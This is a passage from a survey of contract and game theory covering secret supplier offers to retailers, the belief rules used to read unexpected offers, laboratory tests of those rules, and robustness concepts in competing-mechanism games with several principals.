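Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, studied a manufacturer that is the only source of a product, or the most efficient one, and sells it through competing firms. The manufacturer wants to keep the product scarce and expensive. But once one firm has agreed to pay more because the product is scarce, the manufacturer gains by secretly selling more to another. McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, described the same problem as one of renegotiation, in which each firm fears that the supplier will harm it by rewriting a rival's contract.

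### The supplier's temptation

Suppose the retail price is 1 − Q when two retailers together sell Q units, and making and selling the product costs nothing. The supplier offers each retailer a number of units for a fixed fee. Each retailer accepts or refuses, then sells whatever it has bought.

Total revenue is Q(1 − Q), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at Q = ½. If the retailers can see each other's contracts, the supplier can collect all of this by offering each of them ¼ of a unit for 0.125. Both accept and break even.

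If the offers are secret, the supplier can do better by selling one retailer a larger quantity. A retailer whose rival has ¼ of a unit earns *x*(1 − ¼ − *x*) from selling *x* units. The best *x* is 3/8, which earns about 0.141, so the supplier can charge that retailer this amount instead of 0.125. The shop price then falls from ½ to 3/8, and the rival earns only 0.094 from goods that cost it 0.125. A retailer who foresees this will not pay 0.125.

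Hart and Tirole point out that selling the whole ½ to one retailer for 0.25 does not solve the problem either. The supplier could then sell the other retailer an extra ¼ for 0.0625, which would cut the first retailer's revenue to 0.125.

Hart and Tirole argue that some mergers happen because they remove the temptation. If the supplier owns one of the retailers, any unit it sells to the other lowers the price of its own goods, and their joint profit falls. A promise to deal with only one retailer is harder to rely on, because the retailer would have to monitor the supplier's shipments and courts may not enforce the promise. McAfee and Schwartz found that a clause promising every buyer the same terms generally doesn't help, because the supplier can still offer new terms, with a lower price per unit and a higher fixed fee, that only a few buyers would want.

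### Three rules for reading an unexpected offer

As in the games with a delegate, no subgame begins at the reply to an unexpected offer, so subgame perfection hardly limits what a retailer may do. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is not much stricter. A retailer that receives an unexpected offer could believe that the supplier has given its rival a whole unit for free, which would drive the shop price to zero, and it would then refuse to pay anything. If both retailers hold this belief, the supplier's profit can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

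The intuitive criterion doesn't help either. Eguia, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues explain in *Equilibrium Selection in Sequential Games with Imperfect Information* (2018) that the criterion applies to hidden types, and the supplier has none. The retailer is unsure about something else the supplier has done. Economists have therefore mostly assumed a rule for beliefs, usually one of three that McAfee and Schwartz considered.

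Under passive beliefs, a retailer who gets an unexpected offer still thinks that its rival received the offer it was expected to receive. Let *x*\* be the number of units that each retailer is expected to buy. A retailer offered *x* will pay up to *x*(1 − *x*\* − *x*), and the supplier gets the most from it by choosing *x* = (1 − *x*\*)/2. In equilibrium the supplier must want to offer *x*\* itself, so

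*x*\* = (1 − *x*\*)/2, which gives *x*\* = 1/3.

The shop price is then 1/3, each retailer pays 1/9, and the supplier earns 2/9, or about 0.222. This is the outcome of Cournot competition, in which two firms that own the product choose their quantities independently. The retailers break even, as they did when contracts were public, so the supplier bears the whole loss from being unable to commit. The more profitable outcome fails because the supplier could offer both retailers 3/8 of a unit for 0.141 each. Each would accept, believing that only it had a special deal, and the supplier would collect 0.281 in total, which is more than the market can yield.

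Under symmetric beliefs, a retailer that gets an unexpected offer thinks its rival received the same one. It will pay at most *x*(1 − 2*x*) for *x* units, because it expects 2*x* units on the market. This amount is largest at *x* = ¼, so no deviation brings in more than 0.125 from either retailer, and the supplier can earn the full 0.25 even though the offers are secret.

A retailer with wary beliefs assumes that, given the offer it has received, the supplier has made its rival whatever offer is most profitable for the supplier. It also expects the rival to accept and to reason in the same way. In this example, the rival can't see how much the first retailer bought, so its payment depends on how much it expects the first retailer to have bought. The supplier's best offer to the rival is therefore 1/3 of a unit, however much the first retailer buys, and wary beliefs lead to the same outcome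 as passive ones.

Hart and Tirole defended passive beliefs on similar grounds. If changing one contract gives the supplier no reason to change the other, a retailer has no reason to think that the other has changed. Symmetric beliefs are harder to justify, since they require a retailer to think that the supplier has changed both contracts in the same way. That might be reasonable if the supplier were known to use a single price list, but then the offers would not really be secret, because each retailer could infer the other's offer from its own.

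### When the retailers set prices

The argument for passive beliefs depends on the two contracts being separate from the supplier's point of view. Rey and Vergé (2003), in *Bilateral Control with Vertical Contracts*, show that the contracts are not separate if the retailers set prices and order whatever their customers want.

Suppose the two shops are close but imperfect substitutes. A shop that sells *q* units while the other sells *q*′ can charge 1 − *q* − 0.8*q*′. Each contract now has a fixed fee and a wholesale price per unit. Rey and Vergé show that, with passive beliefs, the only possible equilibrium has a wholesale price equal to the production cost, which is zero here. Each shop then charges 1/6, and the supplier earns about 0.154 from the two fees.

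If the supplier raises the wholesale price to 0.1 for one shop only, its profit falls to about 0.147, because that shop charges more and loses some customers to the other shop, where the supplier earns nothing per unit. If the supplier raises the wholesale price to 0.1 for both shops, its profit rises to about 0.163. Each shop expects the other to keep its old price and draw customers away, so it agrees only to a low fee. But both shops raise their prices, so each sells more than it expected, and the supplier earns 0.1 on every unit.

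The supplier would therefore abandon the only possible equilibrium, so no equilibrium with passive beliefs exists. With this kind of demand, the same problem arises if 0.8 is replaced by any number between 0.5 and 1. More generally, it arises when a shop's sales respond to the other shop's price more than half as strongly as to its own.

Wary beliefs can restore an equilibrium. A shop that is offered a higher wholesale price expects its rival to be offered one too, so it expects to lose fewer customers and will pay a higher fee. Rey and Vergé find that, when demand is linear, there is exactly one equilibrium in which beliefs are a polynomial function of the wholesale price. The supplier does better than under passive beliefs, but the shop price remains below the monopoly level. If the supplier may dictate what the shops charge, it can reach the monopoly price by setting the wholesale price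 equal to the shop price, which leaves neither shop a profit margin for the supplier to undercut.

The choice between passive and wary beliefs therefore matters a great deal in some markets and not at all in others. Eguia and colleagues note that Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole defended passive beliefs for retailers that choose quantities but found them much less appealing when retailers compete on price.

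### Attempts to do without a rule

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston's *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities* (2003) looks for predictions that hold whatever the retailers believe. In their model, the supplier offers each retailer a menu and chooses a quantity from it after the retailers accept or refuse. According to Rey and Vergé's summary, menus somewhat reduce the set of possible equilibria under any belief. If each extra unit costs more to make than the last, every equilibrium also approaches the competitive outcome as the number of retailers grows, meaning that the price approaches the cost of the last unit.

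A menu can reassure a retailer who suspects that the supplier has flooded the market. If the supplier has sold a lot to others, further units are expensive to make, so it will choose a small delivery from the menu. A menu does not reassure the retailer in the example with no production costs, because the supplier would always choose the item with the highest fee.

Younghwan In and Julian Wright, in *Signaling Private Choices* (2018), tried to derive the belief from the structure of the game. Suppose the supplier first chose its offer to one retailer and only then its offer to the other. This would not change what anyone knows, so it should not change the outcome. But in the reordered game, the second offer must be the supplier's best choice after any first offer, including an unexpected one. A retailer who receives a surprising offer can then work out what the supplier would offer the other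 retailer. In and Wright require a solution to be the same under either order, a condition called reordering invariance. According to Eguia and colleagues, this condition leads to the same equilibrium as wary beliefs when one supplier deals with two retailers.

Eguia and colleagues add that Roger Myerson's "proper equilibrium" selects the same outcome in the games they studied. It assumes that people are much less likely to make mistakes that hurt them more. A retailer who gets a surprising offer should therefore think that the supplier made the mistake least harmful to itself that could explain the offer, which here means a mistake in that retailer's offer alone.

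### Secret offers in the laboratory

Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001), in *Vertical foreclosure in experimental markets*, ran this kind of market with 99 economics students in Berlin. In most sessions, one student played the supplier and two played retailers. The shop price was 60 if the retailers sold one unit between them, 50 if they sold two, 30 if they sold three and 18 if they sold four. Revenue is highest, at 100, when they sell two units. A retailer whose rival has one unit can earn 60 by selling two, so a supplier who sells one unit to each for 50 faces the same temptation as in the earlier example. The predicted outcome under symmetric beliefs is that each retailer buys one unit for 50, while under passive beliefs each buys two units for 36 in total, which gives a total profit of 72.

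Each session lasted ten rounds. In the last five, suppliers who made secret offers put an average of 3.44 units on the market, compared with 2.31 when both retailers could see both offers. With public offers, suppliers offered exactly two units 80 percent of the time. With secret offers, the most common total was four, but two was also common. Total profit averaged 69.9 with secret offers and 86.0 with public ones.

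The supplier's own profit, however, was only slightly higher with public offers (56.6 on average) than with secret ones (53.0), because retailers rejected offers that left them too little. A supplier that owned one of the retailers earned 90.4. Keeping the same three people together for all ten rounds did not significantly change the results with secret offers.

Offers of one unit for more than 30 and less than 50 can distinguish the two beliefs. A retailer with passive beliefs should refuse such an offer because it expects its rival to have two units, which means a shop price of 30. A retailer with symmetric beliefs should accept because it expects a price of 50. Suppliers made 27 such offers in the last five rounds with secret contracts, and the retailers accepted two-thirds of them.

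Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with beliefs. Even when both retailers could see that they had each received an offer of this kind, they refused 23 percent of them, perhaps because they thought the split unfair or because they made mistakes. The acceptance rate was 10 percentage points lower with secret offers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The retailers also had mixed evidence about what to believe, since the supplier had made the rival an identical offer in only 37 percent of the 27 cases. In questionnaires afterwards, two retailers said they had assumed that both got similar offers, and two others said they had checked whether they would still make money if the rival had two units.

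Martin and colleagues concluded that people probably differ, and worked out what a supplier should do if a share *s* of retailers have symmetric beliefs and the rest have passive ones. The supplier can sell one unit to any retailer for 50, or try to sell two for 60. Retailers with symmetric beliefs refuse the second offer because they expect four units on the market, which would make their two units worth only 36. The supplier therefore has no reason to deviate if

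50 ≥ 60(1 − *s*),

that is, if *s* is at least one in six. In the example with a price of 1 − Q, the same calculation compares 0.125 with 0.141(1 − *s*), and one in nine is enough. A small minority of suspicious retailers can therefore protect the supplier's monopoly, at least in the equilibrium that is best for the supplier.

If fewer than one retailer in six has symmetric beliefs, the model predicts that the supplier will offer two units for more than 36, and that some retailers will refuse but at least 83 percent of such offers will be accepted. In the sessions with secret contracts, retailers accepted 72 percent of 38 such offers. Eguia and colleagues object that the model cannot predict what will happen in a new market, because nobody knows the share of each kind of retailer in advance.

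### Letting the parties talk

Firms usually talk before they sign contracts. Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017), in *Communication in vertical markets*, repeated the experiment with 285 participants in Düsseldorf and let some of them exchange typed messages before the supplier made its offers. In one version, the supplier could chat privately with each retailer, and in another, all three saw every message. The messages were not binding, and the offers remained secret.

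| Average over 15 rounds | No chat | Private chat | Open chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units offered in total | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.41 |
| Offers accepted | 70% | 85% | 89% |
| Same quantity offered to both retailers | 68% | 63% | 88% |
| Total profit | 68.3 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
| Supplier's profit | 45.3 | 51.1 | 42.5 |
| Retailers' combined profit | 23.0 | 31.4 | 47.1 |

Without chat, the result closely matched the Berlin experiment, where suppliers offered 3.64 units on average over all ten rounds. Private chat moved the total about 40 percent of the way towards the monopoly quantity of two units. In theory it might have had the opposite effect, since a supplier could use it to persuade one retailer that it was getting a special deal. Suppliers offered both retailers the same quantity slightly less often than without chat, so more equal treatment doesn't explain the improvement. Moellers and colleagues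 suggest that people may dislike breaking an explicit promise, even when nothing enforces it.

Open chat came close to restoring the monopoly, but the retailers received the gains. Moellers and colleagues attribute this to the chat turning a take-it-or-leave-it offer into a negotiation. In a fourth version, participants could use either channel, and the results were closer to those with open chat. Some suppliers used the chat to sell one retailer the whole quantity as an exclusive deal. Because they could not be held to the exclusivity, this led to oversupply, as Hart and Tirole's argument would predict.

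These results make it harder to choose a belief rule from the order of moves and the payoffs alone. Non-binding chat does not eliminate the original equilibria, but it changed how much suppliers offered and how readily retailers accepted.

### Which beliefs people hold

No group in the Berlin experiment followed any equilibrium exactly, so it is hard to tell which equilibrium fits the data best. Eguia and colleagues therefore designed a simpler game and ran it in Bonn with 144 participants, who played 50 rounds in changing groups of three. The supplier offers each of two retailers a high or a low price. At the high price, a retailer can buy zero or one unit, and at the low price, zero, two or three units.

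The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, both retailers get the low price and buy two units each. In the other, both get the high price and buy one unit each, which earns the supplier more. Passive and wary beliefs select the low-price equilibrium, and symmetric beliefs select the high-price one.

Eguia and colleagues used two versions of the game that differ only in the retailers' payoffs. The three belief rules make the same predictions in both, but the versions differ in how sure a retailer has to be. Suppose everyone expects the high price and a retailer unexpectedly gets the low one. The high-price equilibrium survives only if that retailer chooses two units, because the supplier would profit from selling it three.

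In the first version, the third unit raises the retailer's payoff from 44 to 61 if its rival still has the high price, and lowers it from 42 to 40 if the rival has the low price too. The retailer should stop at two units only if it is about 90 percent sure that the rival also got the low price. In the second version, the third unit raises the payoff from 83 to 85 if the rival has the high price and lowers it from 55 to 31 if the rival has the low price. The retailer should now stop at two if it thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance that the rival got the low price.

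The low-price equilibrium depends on beliefs in the opposite way. It holds only if a retailer who unexpectedly gets the high price refuses it. The retailer should refuse unless it thinks the chance that its rival also got the high price is above 81 percent in the first version, or above 16 percent in the second.

Eguia and colleagues proposed choosing the equilibrium that survives under the widest range of beliefs, which is the low-price one in the first version and the high-price one in the second. Suppliers charged the high price 12 percent of the time in the first version and 72 percent in the second. In the last five rounds, the figures were 8 and 92 percent. In the second half of the experiment, about 74 percent of groups played one of the two equilibria. The new criterion correctly predicted which one for 94 percent of those groups, compared with 54 percent for passive or wary beliefs,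 46 percent for symmetric beliefs, and 50 percent for a random guess.

The criterion treats every possible belief as equally likely, which is hard to defend as a description of how people think. Eguia and colleagues offer it as a second-best option for cases where an economist has no good reason to assume a particular belief, and they do not claim to explain why it works.

After the last round, the experimenters also asked the 48 retailers in each version what price they expected a rival to be offered if they themselves were offered the low price, and if they were offered the high price. In the first version, 30 expected the rival to be offered the low price in both cases, which is the passive belief in a market where the low price is normal. Another 15 expected the rival to be offered the same price as them.

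In the second version, 20 retailers had symmetric beliefs. This is fewer than half, although Eguia and colleagues describe it as most of them. Another 17 expected the rival to get the high price whatever they were offered themselves, which is also a passive belief for people used to a market where the high price was normal. These 17 had little reason to upset the high-price equilibrium, because a third unit would have raised their payoff only from 83 to 85. The success of that equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that people held symmetric beliefs, since it may have succeeded only because retailers with the wrong belief had little to gain by acting on it.

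### Tests of the signalling refinements

Economists have also tested refinements in games where the sender does have a hidden type. *An Experimental Test of Equilibrium Dominance in Signaling Games* (Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt, 1992) used games with two equilibria, only one of which passes the intuitive criterion. Participants tended to play that equilibrium in some of the games, but with other payoffs they moved towards the one the criterion rules out. *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter, 1994) compared a series of increasingly strict refinements. Participants tended to choose the more refined equilibrium when the comparison involved the weaker conditions, but the evidence for the strictest ones was mixed.

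In both kinds of game, changing the payoffs can change how people respond to a surprise, even when the refinement's prediction stays the same. Experimenters can establish this because they know every payoff and can alter one at a time. Laboratory tests are less useful for deciding which belief a retailer would hold about a real supplier. In the Bonn experiment, participants learned after each round what both retailers had been offered, so they could base their beliefs on up to 49 earlier rounds. A firm whose rivals' contracts stay secret may never learn whether its last guess was right, but it may know things that the students did not, such as whether the supplier has broken promises before or can easily increase production.

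## Several principals: testing a deviation against every continuation equilibrium (from 1999)

In the markets with secret offers, one supplier dealt with several retailers. Many agents deal with several principals. A politician hears from rival lobbies, a retailer stocks the goods of competing manufacturers, and a consultant works for several clients at once. Such an agent has information that each principal wants, including what the other principals have offered.

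Economists model such situations with mechanisms, which are rules that turn the messages a principal receives into an action, such as a price or a delivery date. The principals offer their mechanisms at the same time. The agents see all of them, and each agent then sends a message to every principal. For example, a shop that promises to match any lower price uses a simple mechanism that turns a customer's report of a rival's price into the shop's own price.

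If the rival makes the same promise, a full description of either rule has to mention the other, which mentions the first, and so on without end. Preston McAfee raised this problem in 1993 in work on competing auctions. In 1999, Larry Epstein and Michael Peters constructed a language in which agents can describe any mechanism to any principal, and showed that principals lose nothing by using only mechanisms written in it. The language is very complicated, so later authors looked for something simpler. Peters in 2001, and David Martimort and Lars Stole in 2002, showed that menus are enough when there is a single agent. His choice from each principal's menu already reflects what he knows about himself and the other offers. A menu may include actions that he would pick only if another principal had changed her offer.

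### A cartel that relies on its customers

With several agents, the choice of messages can become a coordination problem. Suppose two manufacturers, Red and Blue, sell to the same three retailers. If both charge a high price, each earns 1. If only one charges a low price, it earns 3 and the other loses 1. If both charge a low price, each earns 0. The retailers gain when either firm charges a low price.

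Each manufacturer offers a contract that sets a high price unless at least two retailers report that the other manufacturer has changed its contract, in which case the price is low. In equilibrium nobody reports anything, and both manufacturers earn 1.

Suppose Red switches to a contract that simply fixes the low price. If all three retailers report this to Blue, Blue cuts its price too and Red earns 0. If all three keep quiet, Blue's price stays high and Red earns 3. Both outcomes are continuation equilibria, because no retailer can change the majority alone.

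*Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games* (Han 2021) set out three ways to judge such a deviation. Let C(γ) be the set of continuation equilibria that can follow γ, a list with one mechanism for each principal. As with a single principal, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) includes a rule that picks one member of C(γ) for every γ, and under that rule no principal can gain by changing her mechanism. The economist can therefore have the retailers report Red's price cut, and the cartel is a PBE. A PBE survives a deviation as long as C(γ) contains one continuation bad enough for the deviator.

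The strongly robust PBE, which Han traces to Epstein and Peters, is at the opposite extreme. It requires that no deviation be profitable under any member of C(γ). Red could earn 3 instead of 1 by deviating if the retailers kept quiet, so the cartel fails this test.

Han's own proposal, the robust PBE, is less strict. After a deviation, the agents still tell the other principals what the equilibrium specifies, and only what they tell the deviator can vary. The deviation must be unprofitable under every continuation equilibrium that can arise this way. Under Red's new contract, the retailers have nothing to report to Red, and their reports to Blue stay fixed, so Red earns 0 and the cartel survives.

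Robust PBE is stricter than PBE when the agents coordinate on how to respond to the deviator's own mechanism. Suppose Red's profit does not depend on Blue, and Red earns 1 from a standard product. The retailers know which of two new designs customers want. Red could offer to make whichever design most retailers name, and would earn 3 from the right design and 0 from the wrong one. If each retailer gets the same payment either way, they may all name the right design or all name the wrong one, since no single vote changes the outcome. Under PBE, the economist can assume they would name the wrong one, so Red sticks to the standard product. This equilibrium fails Han's test, because Red would earn more by deviating if they named the right one.

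| Test | Red's equilibrium payoff must be at least | Cartel | Standard product |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBE | what Red gets in the continuation the economist has picked | survives | survives |
| Robust PBE | the most Red could get if only the messages to Red changed | survives | fails |
| Strongly robust PBE | the most Red could get in any continuation | fails | fails |

Han describes the tests as different assumptions about how far a deviator can persuade the agents. In a PBE, the deviator expects to persuade them of nothing, while in a strongly robust PBE she expects to persuade them of everything. In a robust PBE, the agents tell the deviator what she wants them to tell her, and tell the other principals what those principals want. Han considers this reasonable because the agents work for all the principals.

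If Red can redesign its offer, the standard product may fail even the PBE test. Red could let one retailer choose the design alone and pay that retailer a small commission on sales. In the only continuation equilibrium, the retailer then names the right design. So an equilibrium that passes the weakest test when contracts are crude may fail it when they are more refined.

### Why it takes three agents to punish

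The contracts in the cartel are a simple case of what Han calls deviator-reporting mechanisms. In general they work as follows:

1. Each principal has every agent report his private information and name any other principal who has deviated.
2. If more than half of the agents name the same principal, the one receiving the reports switches to a rule, fixed in advance, that hurts the deviator. Otherwise she does what the equilibrium prescribes.
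3. If nobody has deviated, all the agents say so. One false accusation does not make a majority.
4. If someone has deviated, all the agents name her to the other principals. If one agent fails to do so, the rest still form a majority.

With two agents, "more than half" would mean both, so either could block a punishment by keeping quiet. If one report were enough, either could trigger a punishment by lying. With three agents, no single agent can do either. The agents must also have a reason to report their private information truthfully during a punishment. Han assumes that an agent's payoff is a sum with one term for each principal's action, so what an agent tells Blue affects only what he gets from Blue, whatever Red may have offered.

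The punishment can push a deviator down to her minmax value, the lowest payoff the other principals can hold her to when she responds as well as she can to their choices. Red can earn 3 if Blue charges the high price but at most 0 if Blue charges the low price, so Red's minmax value is 0. Han proves that an outcome can arise in a robust PBE exactly when the agents are willing to report truthfully and every principal gets at least her minmax value. The cartel and the outcome in which both firms charge the low price meet this condition, but an outcome in which Red earns 3 and Blue loses 1 does not.

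Han also considers contracts under which the other principals' actions do not depend on whether someone has deviated. The robust equilibria are then the equilibria of a simpler game in which each principal commits to a rule based on the agents' private information. Here, only the two low prices remain.

The idea of having agents vote on punishments comes from Yamashita (2010), *Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents*. Yamashita used a more flexible mechanism, in which agents recommend an entire rule to each principal, and proved a folk theorem that every outcome that gives agents a reason to be truthful, and gives each principal at least a threshold payoff, is an equilibrium outcome. The threshold depends on which mechanisms the principals may use, whereas Han's minmax value depends only on the actions available and the agents' information.

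Yamashita's mechanisms let the agents' messages fully determine each principal's action. Balázs Szentes objected that a principal might prefer to keep the final choice for herself. This can matter with three principals, though not with two if principals can randomise. Suppose that Red, Blue and Green each pick heads or tails, and that Red gets 0 if all three match and 1 otherwise. If Red commits to tossing a coin, the agents can tell Blue and Green, who then both pick heads, and Red gets ½ on average. If Red keeps the choice open, Blue and Green cannot hurt her by both picking heads, because she would pick tails and get 1. The worst they can do to her is toss a coin each, which gives her ¾ on average. Han therefore lets a principal send herself a message at the same time as the agents send theirs.

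### Deviations that no continuation punishes

Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, found a way for a deviator to escape Yamashita's punishments that doesn't depend on how the agents coordinate. A principal can send each agent a private signal about how her mechanism works, so some agents know more about it than others.

In their example, two principals have opposite interests and three agents share the same payoff. The state is L or H with equal chance. Agents 1 and 2 know the state, and agent 3 does not. Principal 1 chooses *a* or *b*, and principal 2 chooses *c* or *d*. Principal 2 gets 5 if principal 1 chooses *a* in state L or *b* in state H, and 6 otherwise. Each agent gets the following:

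| | Principal 2 chooses *c* | Principal 2 chooses *d* |
|---|---|---|
| State L, principal 1 chooses *a* | 8 | 1 |
| State L, principal 1 chooses *b* | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| State H, principal 1 chooses *a* | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| State H, principal 1 chooses *b* | 1 | 8 |

Without private signals, principal 1 can hold principal 2 to a payoff of 5, the lowest in the game, by having the agents report the state. Now suppose principal 2 chooses at random, with *c* somewhat more likely than *d*, and tells only agent 1 the result.

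To hold her to 5, principal 1 must always take the harmful action in both states. Agent 1 has a reason to prevent this if the state is L and he knows that principal 2 has chosen *d*, because the harmful action gives him 1 and the other gives him 4.5. Principal 1 must therefore prevent agent 1 from influencing her choice. Agent 3 cannot help because he does not know the state, which leaves agent 2. But agent 2 does not know what principal 2 has chosen. In state H, the harmful action gives him 1 if she chose *c* and 8 if she chose *d*, so it gives him less than 4.5 on average when *c* is more likely. He therefore prefers that principal 1 choose *a* in both states.

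Principal 2 thus gets more than 5 whatever mechanism principal 1 uses and however the agents coordinate. Attar and colleagues put her payoff at 5⅙ or more in every equilibrium of the game with private signals. If she told both informed agents what she had chosen, they could check each other's reports and the punishment would work again. An earlier paper, *On Private Communication in Competing Mechanism Games* (Attar, Campioni and Piaser, 2017), gives an example without private information in which none of Yamashita's equilibria survives a deviation that uses private communication.

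An equilibrium of this kind fails even the weakest test. PBE lets the economist pick the continuation equilibrium that is worst for a deviating principal, but this can't deter her if she can offer a mechanism that makes her better off in every continuation equilibrium.

Private signals can also make new outcomes possible. In another of Attar and colleagues' examples, each agent learns nothing about a principal's decision from his own signal, but the agents' combined signals reveal it. The agents can then help two principals coordinate without any agent learning enough to misuse the information. In general, when principals can send such signals, economists can restrict attention to a single round of communication in which each agent reports his private information and the signals he received from the other principals. This works with as few as two agents.

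### When a principal keeps some choices open

A contract may also leave a principal some freedom after she hears the messages. Han and Xiong (2023), in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment*, studied several principals with one agent, whose message may narrow a principal's options without determining her action. In their first example, each of two principals chooses 0 or 1, and the agent gets the same payoff as principal 1.

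| Payoffs of principals 1 and 2 | Principal 2 chooses 0 | Principal 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses 0 | 0, 0 | 8, −8 |
| Principal 1 chooses 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The principals cannot reach the outcome (1, 1) if the agent picks their actions from menus. Principal 2's menu would have to include 1, and principal 1 could offer a menu containing only 0. The agent would then pick 1 from principal 2's menu, which gives principal 1 and the agent 8 each.

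Suppose instead that principal 1 publicly commits to 1 and principal 2 keeps both actions open. Principal 2 then chooses 1, because that gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Its threat to choose 0 if principal 1 commits to 0 is credible, because the alternative would give it −8. No contract that principal 1 could publicly offer gives it more than 1 in any continuation equilibrium, so this outcome passes the strictest test.

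Because the principal can make some decisions later, the agent's message also affects what she believes when she makes them. Two workers might pick the same salary but reveal different things about how productive they are, and the firm might then give them different workloads. A menu of salaries does not capture this difference. In their 2026 paper, Han and Xiong solve the problem with menus that have recommendations attached. The agent picks one of the terms the principal has committed to and recommends what she should do about the decisions she has left open. The recommendation does not bind her, but in equilibrium she follows it because it is best for her given what she learns from the agent's message. A firm with two possible salaries therefore has only three contracts to consider: either salary alone, or a choice between them, each with every feasible recommendation allowed.

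The freedom to adjust terms later sometimes makes no difference. Washington State, for example, lets commercial insurers adjust a premium in several lines of business by up to 25 percent. Suppose an insurer wants to promise a customer a premium of 100 but knows that, after learning more about the customer, it would rather charge 120. It can set the basic premium at 80, and it will later raise it to 100, the most it is allowed to charge. Han and Xiong show that a principal can always use the limits in this way if both sides care only about the final figure and her payoff has a single peak.

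This trick cannot be used when the later choice concerns something different, such as the pace of work under a fixed salary. Han and Xiong give an example in which two firms hire the same worker. His productivity θ, which only he knows, is equally likely to be any value between 3 and 4. Each firm first commits to a level of support *x* and later chooses how intensively he must work, *y*. A firm's profit is (1 + 17*x*′/21)*y*θ − *x*², where *x*′ is the other firm's support. The worker leaves a firm if *y*² is more than *x*θ.

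If each firm may offer only a single level of support, there is an equilibrium in which both choose *x* = 3 and then *y* = 3. The least productive worker is just willing to stay, and each firm earns 27 on average. A firm that offered a support level of 2 instead would earn about 25.4, and one that offered 4 would earn about 25.6. Offering a menu of support levels does not help either, because a worker who reveals that he is more productive gives the firm a reason to make him work harder, until the least productive worker who made the same choice is barely willing to stay.

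Han and Xiong prove more generally that equilibria in single offers survive deviations to any mechanism under three conditions. The agent's total payoff must be the sum of his payoffs from the two principals, and he must be able to leave each of them separately. After any deviation, there must also be a continuation in which his dealings with the other principal do not depend on what he tells the deviator. By "robust" they mean only that each deviation has at least one continuation in which the deviator does not gain. PBE uses the same weak test, and the result does not rule out other continuations in which the deviator gains.

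### Punishments that nobody can enforce

In Han's model a principal can commit to a punishment that she would not want to carry out. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) drops this assumption. Its players offer one another reciprocal contracts, which take effect only if they match. If one player offers something different, all the contracts are void and everyone does whatever is best for them. So a firm cannot, for example, threaten to cut its price to zero if a rival refuses to join a cartel.

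The players can still affect the outcome of a refusal, because that outcome depends on what they then believe about one another. In Celik and Peters's example, two firms make the same product, and its price is 80 minus their total output. Firm 1's unit cost is equally likely to be 48 or 56, and firm 2's is equally likely to be 52 or 80. Each firm knows only its own cost. If firm 1 has a cost of 48 and refuses to join the cartel, and nobody's beliefs change, its expected profit is 196 by Celik and Peters's formulas.

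If firm 2 instead takes the refusal as a sign that firm 1 has the higher cost, firm 2 expects less competition and produces more, which lowers firm 1's expected profit to about 188.1. PBE allows this belief because nobody refuses in equilibrium. Celik and Peters mention stricter rules, such as leaving beliefs about the refuser unchanged, but do not impose them.

Firm 2 can lower this profit a little further by revealing something about its cost when it offers its contract. Suppose it can announce either that its cost is certainly 80 or that there is an 80 percent chance that it is 52. It always makes the second announcement if its cost is 52, and does so a quarter of the time if its cost is 80, so the announcements are accurate on average. Firm 1 would earn 256 by refusing after the first announcement, which comes three times in eight, and 144 by refusing after the second, for an average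 of 186.

Firm 1 is worse off with more information because firm 2 knows firm 1 has it. After the second announcement, firm 1 cuts its output. Firm 2 expects this and, when its cost is 52, raises its own output from about 9.1 to 10. Firm 1 may therefore accept cartel terms that it would otherwise reject. Celik and Peters show that reciprocal contracts can support outcomes that a central designer cannot achieve if the designer must offer terms everyone accepts and cannot punish a refusal.

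Celik and Peters assume that the game after a refusal has a single equilibrium for any given beliefs. The economist can therefore choose what the players infer from a refusal, but not which equilibrium follows from those beliefs.

### How much one continuation should count

Han and Xiong justify the weak test on the grounds that a deviating principal does not choose which continuation follows. But her rivals do not choose it either. Under PBE, a deviation counts as deterred if just one continuation is bad for the deviator. This shows that an outcome is possible but gives little reason to expect it, particularly if the agents would have to coordinate on a different continuation after each deviation. The same issue arises with a single principal if one thinks of her as competing with her later self when she renegotiates.

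Strong robustness guards against a convenient choice of continuation, but it treats a deviator as if she could always get the agents to do what suits her best. Han also notes that nobody has worked out in general which outcomes satisfy it. A less extreme approach would be to calculate how likely the favourable continuation must be for a deviation to be profitable. In the cartel, Red gains on average from cutting its price if the chance that the retailers keep quiet is more than one in three.

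After Red cuts its price, the retailers have a good reason to report the cut, because Blue will then cut its price too. The retailers therefore prefer the continuation that punishes Red, but strong robustness rejects the cartel because of a continuation in which they all forgo a gain.

But the retailers would also gain from the same reports even if nobody had cut a price. If they all told Blue that Red had changed its contract, and told Red the same about Blue, both prices would fall, and this too is a continuation equilibrium. The cartel therefore relies on the retailers to coordinate in their own interest after a deviation and against it the rest of the time. The three tests do not detect this weakness because they cover only what happens after a deviation.

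Han's further condition does detect it. A robust PBE is "uniquely implementable" if the principals who have not deviated do the same thing in every continuation equilibrium, with or without a deviation. Such an equilibrium is also strongly robust. The cartel fails this condition, but a pair of contracts that fix the low price meets it, because they leave the retailers nothing to coordinate on.

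## Contracts that send private messages to deter renegotiation (from 2007)

A principal who expects to be tempted by renegotiation could include a clause forbidding any changes to the contract, but courts in England and the United States generally refuse to enforce such clauses. Economists often cite *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, a New York case of 1919. A mining company had sent an employee to the Yukon to investigate claims. His contract barred him from similar business of his own and allowed changes only in writing. He bought a share in some neighbouring claims, and the company's president and general manager agreed to it orally. When the company later demanded his profits, Judge Benjamin Cardozo upheld the oral consent, writing that "those who make a contract, may unmake it," and that this applies to a clause forbidding changes too.

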